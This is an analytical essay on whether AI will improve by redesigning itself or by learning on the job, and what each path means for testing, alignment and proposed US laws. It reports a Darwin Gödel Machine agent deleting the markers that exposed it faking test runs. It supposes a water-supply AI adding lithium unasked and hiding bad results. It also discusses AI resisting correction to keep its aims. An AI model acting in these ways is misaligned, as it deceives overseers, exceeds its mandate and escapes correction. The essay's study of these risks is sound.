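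In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) generalize this condition and compare it with data. They measure AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating with no further growth in staff or computing if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since coding agents arrived is 9 per cent per point. Over ten points, that would make research about 2.4 times as productive, short of the 4 times needed. They add that the gain per point has been rising, so AI might pass the threshold soon.

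They also correct Good's inference. AI could take over all of AI research without causing an intelligence explosion if the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than AI's ability to find them.

People use "recursive self-improvement" in several ways, which makes some disagreements look larger than they are. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in a METR note also called *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that some people use the term whenever AI helps to improve AI. Others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth, or for AI that improves itself with no human help. An AI that redesigned its own learning machinery with r = 1/2 would be improving itself recursively, but the result would not be an explosion.

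Nor can anyone tell from the speed of progress alone whether it will keep accelerating. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the one for epidemics:

R_AI = χa / σ.

Here a is how much a small gain in capability raises the productivity of research, χ is the share of that benefit that reaches the next model after testing and training, and σ is how much the same gain lowers productivity by using up easy improvements. Suppose a gain would make research 4 per cent more productive, only half of that benefit reaches the next model, and further progress becomes 2 per cent harder. Then R_AI is 1. More computers or staff would speed everything up without changing R_AI, so a rich company could progress very quickly even with R_AI below 1.

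Even if R_AI is above 1, the pace of improvement depends on how long each development cycle takes. In Burtsev's model, a small gain can grow at most R_AI-fold per cycle. If R_AI is 1.5 and a new model takes four months, the gain grows less than 3.4-fold in a year, however much research the company does. Yudkowsky's example of the first nuclear reactor shows how much such delays can matter. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 more, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes because a small share of them appeared only after a delay. If all of them had appeared at once, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same average.

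Companies also learn from each other. Suppose a gain at one of two laboratories leads to 0.7 times as much further gain there and 0.4 times as much at the other. Each laboratory alone is below the threshold, but together they reach 1.1.

Burtsev expects any such period to end, because progress within one approach to AI becomes harder as the approach nears its limits. A major new architecture could then extend those limits. This is a reason to think redesign would be valuable to an AI that had almost stopped improving, but Burtsev assumes that the limits exist and doesn't show that a human-level learner would have them.

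### Programs that rewrite programs

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a machine that would change its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. He called it a *Gödel machine*, after the logician Kurt Gödel. It would work roughly like this:

1. The machine starts with a program for doing its job and a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its code, its goal and its environment.
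2. It spends some of its time searching for proofs about its own code.
3. It looks for a proof that switching to a particular new program now would serve its goal better than continuing to search.
4. If it finds one, it makes the switch. The new program can replace any part of the old one, including the part that searches for proofs.

The comparison in step 3 prevents hasty changes. If the machine could expect to find a much better program by waiting another hour, it couldn't prove that it should switch now. Schmidhuber showed that, because of this comparison, every change the machine makes is the best choice, provided the axioms are true.

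To prove that a new update rule would learn chemistry faster, a Gödel machine would need an exact description of chemistry and of everything it might have to learn about the subject. Some real improvements would also be impossible to prove, because every consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, as Gödel showed. In the Der Spiegel article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, Schlak (2026) reports that the Gödel machine remains a theory and that such proofs are very hard to construct in practice.

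Later systems test their changes instead of proving that they will help. Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes it as an agent for improving algorithms, including those used to train the models it runs on. An engineer marks the parts of a program that AlphaEvolve may edit and supplies a second program to score the results. Gemini models propose changes, and AlphaEvolve keeps the best versions as starting points for more. It made one piece of code used in training Gemini 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. The new code did the same calculations faster, so it did not change how Gemini learns.

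In the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in the same month, a programming agent edits the program that gives its language model tools and instructions. The model's weights stay frozen. In each round, the system picks an agent from its collection, and that agent analyses its failures and rewrites part of its program. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the collection if it still works. Over 80 rounds, the share of real software faults that the best agent could repair rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

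Among other things, the agents learned to read part of a file instead of all of it, to compare several solutions, and to keep a record of failed attempts. The system did worse when the original agent made all the changes, so the improved agents were also better at improving agents. Like Eurisko, the system found a way to cheat. When the researchers rewarded it for no longer pretending to have run its tests, one agent removed the markers they used to detect the pretence.

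In *Hyperagents* (March 2026), Zhang and colleagues also let the system edit its own procedure for proposing changes, and it added a lasting memory and a way to track its performance. These additions, made in one field, also helped in others. Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch*, from the same month, gave an agent the training code of nanochat, a small language model he had built to match GPT-2 cheaply. In two days the agent ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 useful changes, such as changes to weight decay, the optimiser's settings and the range of the attention mechanism. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

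| System | What it could edit | Did it change learning machinery? |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Marked parts of other programs, some of them used to train Gemini | No, it made the same calculations faster |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The program around a frozen model | Slightly, in how an agent records its attempts |
| Hyperagents | The same, and the procedure for proposing changes | Slightly, mainly in the design of its memory |
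| Autoresearch | The training code of a small model | Yes, but that of a different model |

None of these systems did everything that recursive self-improvement requires. Autoresearch improved a learner, but the agent making the improvements didn't become a better learner itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine used its gains to make further changes, but it couldn't change the weights or training of its underlying model.

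Schlak writes that, as of July 2026, no AI could create a complete, improved copy of itself. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, told him that people still decide which code an AI should improve, and that AI isn't good enough at judging its own results. If an AI can't tell whether its new version is better, it may not improve beyond the first round. Clune, who now runs a company trying to build self-improving AI, put the chance of success at 10 per cent within two years and 50 per cent within five.

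In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), Cunningham and Shetty compare an AI that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. They note that Karpathy and others think AI has so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. If the robot never learns to reach higher, it will speed up the harvest once and then be of little use.

### METR's evidence from inside a laboratory

In late 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the best evidence so far on how much AI speeds up AI research. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing researchers and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised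 if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, it calculated a factor of 1.9 (range 1.5 to 2.8). When it included models from all developers, the factor was 1.4.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. If the rate of progress has risen from 1 to 2, AI accounts for about 0.8 of that increase. Readers can't fully check this estimate because, as METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

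Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. From a simple extrapolation, he thinks full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. But Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks, and a doubled pace could come from a one-time gain. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time writing code, and AI now does this almost instantly. Their research would go twice as fast, but further improvements in coding AI would hardly speed it up more. According to METR's *Notes*, Anthropic's staff now add eight times as much code per day as they did before AI, so the rest of the work has evidently sped up less than the coding.

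METR's tests of publicly available models also suggest that AI is better at some parts of research than at others. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures models by how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this length doubled every four months in METR's original results, and some abilities are still improving exponentially now that the tests include much longer tasks. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI that redesigns itself has to choose which ideas to pursue, which seems more like designing a good test than writing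 a program.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel objected that it was very implausible that a million automated researchers could discover how to learn from experience when they lacked a child's ability to learn. A reader replied that the researchers wouldn't need a flash of insight, only to speed up the ordinary process of research. If METR is right about Anthropic, models that still learn poorly from experience are already speeding up research. They haven't yet produced a human-level learner, so Patel could still be right that the last step requires something they lack.

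### Experiments and computing power

Even a brilliant AI researcher has to test ideas, and tests take computing power. Suppose that research output depends on computing for experiments, K, and on the number of researchers, L, in this way:

research per month = K^(2/3) × L^(1/3).

If a company runs a thousand times as many AI researchers on the same experimental computers, it gets only ten times as much research. Doubling software efficiency then raises research output by 26 per cent, and progress accelerates only if r is greater than 3. In the earlier example with r = 2, each doubling would now take about 12 per cent longer than the last.

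Better software may also reduce the computing each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, a company can train twice as many small test models on the same computers, and the computing bottleneck largely disappears. This doesn't help if researchers must test their ideas on models as large as the best ones, because those keep growing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested both assumptions on data from four leading laboratories. When they ignored the growing size of the best models, researchers seemed able to make up for a shortage of computing. When they accounted for it, researchers and computing were each of little use without the other. They had data from too few laboratories and years to establish which assumption was right.

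Sutskever argued for small experiments in his November 2025 interview with Patel. AlexNet, the network that began the current era of AI in 2012, was trained on two graphics chips. No experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips, which he compared to about two of today's. He concluded that building the best system may need the most computing, but proving a new idea doesn't. Patel objected that people adopted the transformer widely only after it had worked at larger and larger scales, and asked how a company with fifty promising ideas could tell which was the next transformer without testing them at large scale.

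The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was much smaller in small networks, which supports Patel here. A researcher limited to small tests might discover an idea like the transformer but fail to recognise how good it was. An AI with better judgement would waste fewer experiments, but it would still have to wait for the large ones to finish.

### Growth without self-redesign

Byrnes expects a sudden rise to superintelligence, but he doesn't think self-improvement will cause it. *Foom & Doom 1* uses Bostrom's terms to contrast his view with that of forecasters who concentrate on language models. Those forecasters expect improvement to become much harder, and expect AI researchers to overcome this by increasing their effort even faster. Byrnes thinks that once someone has found the right kind of learning algorithm, improvement will be easy all the way from the first impressive result to superintelligence,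 so ordinary effort would be enough. He expects that rise to take two years at most, and thinks it might happen within a single training run.

Byrnes's main argument is that progress would be slow only if some obstacle slowed it. That obstacle would have to let a system do impressive intellectual work but keep it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of research. Byrnes can't think of one, but there are candidates, such as a loss of plasticity that appears only after very long training, or research problems that keep getting harder. He estimates zero to thirty person-years of further research. Unless the figure turns out to be zero, his forecast also includes some redesign by people.

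Byrnes doubts that it will matter much when AI can do excellent AI research. He thinks an AI would get that good at research through a general ability to work things out, so it would already be as good at everything else. Today's models don't fit this view well, because they help a great deal with AI research but still lack many of a human researcher's abilities. Byrnes groups language models with search engines and programming libraries, as useful tools that never replace the researcher, though if METR's estimate is right, they are already unusually powerful tools.

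In his interview with Sutskever, Patel described another way a human-level learner could become more capable. Copies of it would take different jobs throughout the economy, learn them as people do, and merge what they had learned. The resulting model could do every job, so Patel considers it functionally superintelligent even if nobody has improved its software. Sutskever agreed that such a learner would join an organisation much as a new employee does. When Patel asked whether an intelligence explosion would follow, Sutskever predicted only that the economy would grow very rapidly, at a speed that is hard to foresee.

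In his December essay, Patel expects this kind of learning to be the main source of improvement after AI reaches human level. He credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with suggesting that specialised agents might regularly bring their experience back to a central "hive mind" model. But he expects diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, but the millionth would rarely see anything the others had missed. He suspects that the benefit follows a power law. If skill grew as the number of copies to the power of 0.3, a thousand copies would make the model about eight times as skilled as one copy would, but a second thousand would raise its skill by only 23 per cent.

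Pooling also needs a reliable way to merge what the copies have learned, and current methods for combining adapters are at an early stage. If the original code can't merge what they learn, someone will have to redesign the system once before it can grow this way.

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, has built a reasoning system, NARS, on the principle that learning should change a system's knowledge but not its basic design. NARS's rules of inference and its way of managing memory are fixed, but it acquires beliefs, concepts and skills from experience and revises them when new evidence arrives. Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with too little knowledge and too few resources. A system's design determines this ability, so its intelligence stays roughly constant while its skills grow. In 2018 he and two colleagues criticised forecasts of an intelligence explosion,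 which they thought confused intelligence with skill.

The distinction is useful, but much of Wang's conclusion follows from his definition. If "intelligence" means what the design provides, a system with a fixed design can't become more intelligent, whatever it learns to do. That leaves open whether its skills would level off just above those of a human expert or keep growing for centuries, and whether a better design would help.

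### Would anyone leave the gain unused?

Redesign can be worth doing even if it is unnecessary. Suppose an AI has W years of study left at its present speed and could spend T years on a redesign that would make it learn s times as fast. The redesign saves time if

W > Ts / (s − 1).

If the redesign takes a year and doubles the AI's speed, it saves time when more than two years of study remain. If it makes the AI only 10 per cent faster, more than eleven years must remain.

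Redesign is far more worthwhile with many copies, because they can all use the same new design. If 1 per cent of the copies work on it for a year and then all of them learn twice as fast, the group makes up the lost time in about four days. The group loses more time if the new machinery can't use the old weights, since the copies must then learn everything again. Byrnes guesses that this would take a brain-like AI a couple of weeks.

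A human-level learner that wanted to achieve as much as possible would therefore usually have a reason to improve its machinery, just as a carpenter with years of work ahead has a reason to sharpen the saw. Yudkowsky points out that a rational agent would compare its options and invest where the return is highest. That would sometimes mean buying more computers. But chips are expensive and take time to make, while every copy can adopt a better update rule as soon as testing is finished.

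AI companies have already decided to pursue the gains from redesign. Anthropic and OpenAI have said publicly that they plan to use their models to develop the next ones, as Davidson, Halperin and colleagues note in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Whitfill and Wu quote Dario Amodei's view that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Investors have given Clune's company, Recursive Superintelligence, more than $650 million. These companies have enough reason to pursue redesign if they expect that a rival who does so will get ahead, even if they don't believe it is necessary.

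Developers could still hold back from redesigning the learner. Cunningham and colleagues think politics and regulation could slow the process considerably even if the technical conditions for acceleration were met. A company that stopped alone would probably fall behind, so its restraint would last longer if its rivals accepted the same limits. The developers, or the AI itself, might also refuse a particular redesign because they couldn't be sure the new system would have the same goals as the old one.

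## What does the answer change for alignment?

Alignment is the work of getting an AI to pursue the aims its developers intend. At present, developers do most of this work before release. They train a model to behave well, test it, and publish the results, and the model's weights then stay the same. This approach stops working if AI improves mainly through what it learns, because the system people use in September will know things that the system tested in March did not. If AI improves mainly through redesign, people can test each new system before it starts work, but it may not have the old one's aims.

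Suppose a town employs an AI to run its water supply, and the developers have trained it to protect the residents' health.

### Testing a system that keeps learning

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes writes that a continual learner's abilities are hard to determine, partly because it may fail to understand something when people test it, then work it out later. For example, if testers ask the AI before release how someone could contaminate the water without setting off the sensors, it fails because it knows nothing about these sensors, and the testers report that it lacks this dangerous ability. After six months in the job, it has read the manuals and repaired dozens of sensors, and it could answer easily even though its code hasn't changed.

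Testers could instead measure how fast the AI learns, by giving it the manuals and a week to practise. But a human-level learner can by definition learn any subject that a capable person can. Testers would therefore find that the AI could eventually acquire almost any dangerous skill that people have.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data would also protect people less if a system keeps learning after release. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that such a system could read the missing material later. A malicious user could also supply it one harmless-looking piece at a time. That is harder to detect than a request to fine-tune a model on a whole dataset, which a company can scan in advance.

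Stephanie Chan (2026), in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, explains why methods built for a static model work badly for one that keeps changing. Companies publish test results with a new model, but these describe the model only as it was on the day of release. The reinforcement learning that makes a model behave well is a huge and expensive part of training, so a company can't repeat it after every update. Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company having its own model, which learns about the business and updates every minute. That would produce 720,000 new versions a day. Cheaper tests would not entirely solve the problem, because a model given the same tests repeatedly may learn to do well on those tests in particular.

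The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a model could also forget its safety training, because later learning changes the same weights that store it. Chan quotes a finding that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets can weaken safety training. She suggests that continual learning might avoid such problems if researchers solved it in the right way. Preventing forgetting would preserve what the water AI learned about refusing dangerous requests, but it wouldn't determine how the AI behaves in situations that arise only because it now knows more.

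Some methods could still work, such as having a separate program check each output as the system produces it, or testing for things that should stay the same whatever the system learns. For example, traffic laws may change between 2025 and 2030, but a self-driving car should still obey them as strictly at night as by day, and testers can check this without knowing the current law. Chan doubts that these methods are enough, since they aren't enough for today's models.

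Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, propose testing how a system's behaviour develops. Developers would let copies of the system learn for a long time in a simulated setting, pausing the learning at intervals to test them. They would then use the records to train a program that forecasts how a deployed system will change.

Such forecasts may fail as long-range weather forecasts do, because tiny differences can grow quickly. A difference between two copies that doubled every day would be about a billion times as large after a month. A system might also settle into one of several lasting patterns of behaviour, and the simulation might never produce the worst of them. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that only experiments can show how serious these obstacles are. They suggest that developers choose update rules that shrink small differences,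 and build in ways to pause or undo learning. Both would change the learning machinery, so a learner that can become more capable without a redesign might still need one before anyone could test it properly.

### How aims change when concepts change

When the water AI starts work, its concept of health covers little more than infections and poisons. After reading a great deal of medicine, it counts tooth decay and depression as threats to health too. It finds studies that link traces of lithium in drinking water to lower suicide rates, and begins to add lithium. Nobody has edited its code, and it would still describe its aim in the same words. Some residents might approve, but the town never decided to medicate them.

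*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes several ways an AI's values could change as it learns. An AI whose developers want it to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases where these aims conflict, and may resolve them by ranking one aim above the others. It may also come to see many of its values as instances of a simpler one, as utilitarians do when they start from ordinary moral intuitions and end up caring mainly about total welfare.

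A change of belief about the world can have the same effect. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that a person's identity over time is only psychological continuity, and argued from this that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future and not at all about other people's. An AI that values the welfare of conscious beings might similarly conclude that consciousness, as people usually understand it, does not exist. It could then keep caring about whatever it used to call consciousness, care about something else instead, or stop caring. Because these are human examples and thought experiments, they show that such changes are possible but not how often an AI would undergo them.

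A model with frozen weights and no stored memory can reach the same conclusions by reasoning, but it loses them when the conversation ends. A continual learner can keep them, and any copies that share its memory may acquire them too.

The job may also teach bad habits. Employees rewarded for billable hours can become less honest about how they spend their time. If the water AI learned from the number of complaints it received, it might discover that residents complain less when it withholds bad test results. Developers can remove such lessons from the training data before release, but afterwards most of the data comes from the job.

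Chan borrows a possible remedy from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who compared a person's beliefs to a web. Experience easily changes the beliefs at the edge, while those at the centre, such as the rules of logic, rarely change. She asks whether an AI could hold its fundamental values at the centre. This might stop the water AI from abandoning the aim of protecting health, but it would not settle what counts as health, because that depends on medical knowledge towards the edge, which must keep changing if the AI is to learn.

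If the AI stored what it learned as readable notes, people or a monitoring program could notice the new idea about lithium before the AI acted on it. But if Byrnes is right that learning a really new field requires changing the weights, the notes will be least informative in the fields where the AI is learning most. Continual learning also helps with alignment, because once the town objects, the developers can teach the AI within days that it needs the residents' consent, without waiting for the next model.

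### Keeping the same aims after a redesign

A redesign is easier to inspect. Suppose the developers, or the water AI itself, propose a new kind of network with a better memory. Engineers can read the new code, test the new system before it controls any pumps, and keep the old one in reserve. But the aim of protecting the residents' health is in the old network's weights, not in the code, and the new network can't use those weights.

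A successor can be trained to make the same decisions as its predecessor, but testing can't show that it always will. If the two agree on 10,000 test decisions in a row, we can be 95 per cent confident that they would disagree on no more than about 3 in 10,000 decisions of the same kind. At 100,000 decisions a day, that still allows about 30 disagreements a day. The estimate also doesn't cover situations missing from the tests, such as a drought in which the AI must choose which district to cut off. A more capable successor will find options that never occurred to its predecessor, and records of old decisions can't show how it will judge them.

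The risk grows with the number of redesigns. If each one preserves the system's aims with probability q, independently of the others, then

probability that the aims survive n redesigns = qⁿ.

If q is 99 per cent, this is 61 per cent after 50 redesigns and 37 per cent after 100. Rapid self-improvement would fit those redesigns into less time, so people would have less chance to notice a mistake.

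One reply is that an AI unsure of its successor might refrain from building it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an AI will usually try to preserve its aims, because a successor with different ones would do less to achieve them. Suppose the AI expects a gain G if its aims survive the redesign and a loss L if they don't, and thinks they will survive with probability p. It should go ahead only if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means that

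p > L / (G + L).

If the loss from a failed redesign would be nine times as large as the gain from a successful one, the AI needs to be more than 90 per cent sure that the redesign will succeed. A water AI that already does its job well has little to gain from a redesign and should be hard to persuade.

An AI that required certainty might never approve a successor as good as itself. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff considered an AI that acts only when it can prove an action is safe. To approve a successor that works the same way, it would have to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that no consistent system of ordinary mathematics can prove this about itself, so the simplest AI of this kind could trust only successors that reason from weaker assumptions than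 its own. A real AI would more likely rely on tests and accept some risk.

An AI might accept a lot of risk if a rival was about to replace it anyway, since it would have less to lose. An AI that cares only about finishing today's task may not mind what its successor does. The same loyalty to its own aims that makes an AI cautious could also lead it to resist developers who want to correct those aims. This caution is useful to people only if the developers got the aims right to begin with, or made willingness to accept correction one of them.

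How much an AI's caution about building successors limits its capabilities depends on whether it must be redesigned to keep improving. If it must, an AI that refuses to build any successor will stay near the limit of its present design. If it can improve without redesign, it can refuse to build successors and still become far more capable by studying, running faster and making copies of itself.

### What the proposed rules would catch

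The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), one of the main American proposals for regulating advanced AI, is a U.S. House bill that Congress has not passed. Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced it, and Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised it. The July 2026 text would apply to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the developer adds later. A model that started at 8 × 10^25 operations and used another 10^23 a day to keep learning would therefore reach the threshold after 200 days. Notes that an AI writes for itself would not count toward the total.

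The threshold would work less well if AI improves through redesign, because better learning machinery needs less computing. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan says most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than the threshold, and the July text would let officials raise it but not lower it. At the extreme, Byrnes guesses that a brain-like AI would need a thousandth of the computing that companies used to train language models in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of that year, took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, so such an AI would need about 1/40,000 of the threshold. If he is right, tens of thousands of people and organisations could train one, and he thinks government monitoring of every giant data centre would help only a little.

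The July text also calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk when a company makes a "substantial modification", which is a significant change in how it deploys a model. Adding a feature is one of the text's examples, so switching on continual learning would probably qualify, but what the model learned afterwards probably wouldn't, because the company would still be deploying it in the same way.

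*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised bill with two others. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. It would also let a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, limit "the rate of growth in capabilities" or the resources that go into development, and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect allow the Center to ban fully automated AI research.

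| Proposed rule | Growth through learned content | Growth through redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold (FRONTIER, July text) | Catches only training by the developer | Misses efficient new designs |
| Approval before release (MONITOR) | Catches only what the model knows at release | Catches a new model when the company releases it |
| Tests before internal use (SAFE) | Catches only what the model knows at that point | Catches a new model before it can help to design the next |
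| Limits on growth in capabilities (SAFE) | Catches it if someone keeps measuring | Catches it |
| Human oversight of development (SAFE) | Misses learning on the job | Catches AI that redesigns AI |

Of these rules, only the limit on growth in capabilities could fully cover a system that learns on the job, and it would face the measurement problems that Chan and Pacchiardi's group describe. Two other parts of the SAFE AI Act don't depend on how a system acquired an ability. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists mandatory incident reports. Both rules would apply to the lithium in the water only after the AI had added it.

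Timing may matter more than any of this. The government could order a halt in an emergency almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed, but most of the Act's other measures would begin 18 months later. If superintelligence comes as suddenly as Byrnes expects, it could arrive before those measures take effect.

A California bill introduced in December 2026 would make the largest developers wait for a set period after a model's weights last changed before using it to automate AI research, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). A redesigned model would have to wait once, but a model whose weights changed every day could never do such research unless its developer paused the learning for long enough. The bill would not affect an AI that learned by writing notes instead of changing its weights.

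### If both happen together

An earlier essay in the same series as *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives a reason to think improvement through redesign and improvement through learning will be hard to separate. Finding better ways for AI to learn on the job is a large part of AI research. If AI takes over that research, it will redesign the way it learns, and what it learns on the job will make it better at redesign. On this view, developers have to prepare for both at once, and it hardly matters which contributes more.

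It matters whether AI needs redesign to keep improving, even though we have to prepare for both possibilities. Suppose governments agree that neither AIs nor people may change an AI's training code. If a human-level learner needs redesign to go much further, the agreement limits how capable AI can become. If it can do so through learning alone, AI could go far beyond human ability without anyone breaking the agreement, and governments that relied on it would have prepared for the dangers of redesign but not for those of learning.

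The distinction also helps people find out what went wrong. Suppose the water AI stops publishing bad test results a week after an update to its code. The update may be responsible, or the AI may have learned the habit from that week's complaints. If the developers saved a copy from just before the update, they can give it the same week's experience under the old code. If the copy also starts to hide results, undoing the update won't help, and the developers must change what the AI learns from. This comparison requires separate records of code changes and of the AI's experience, and enough time between updates for the effects of each to show.
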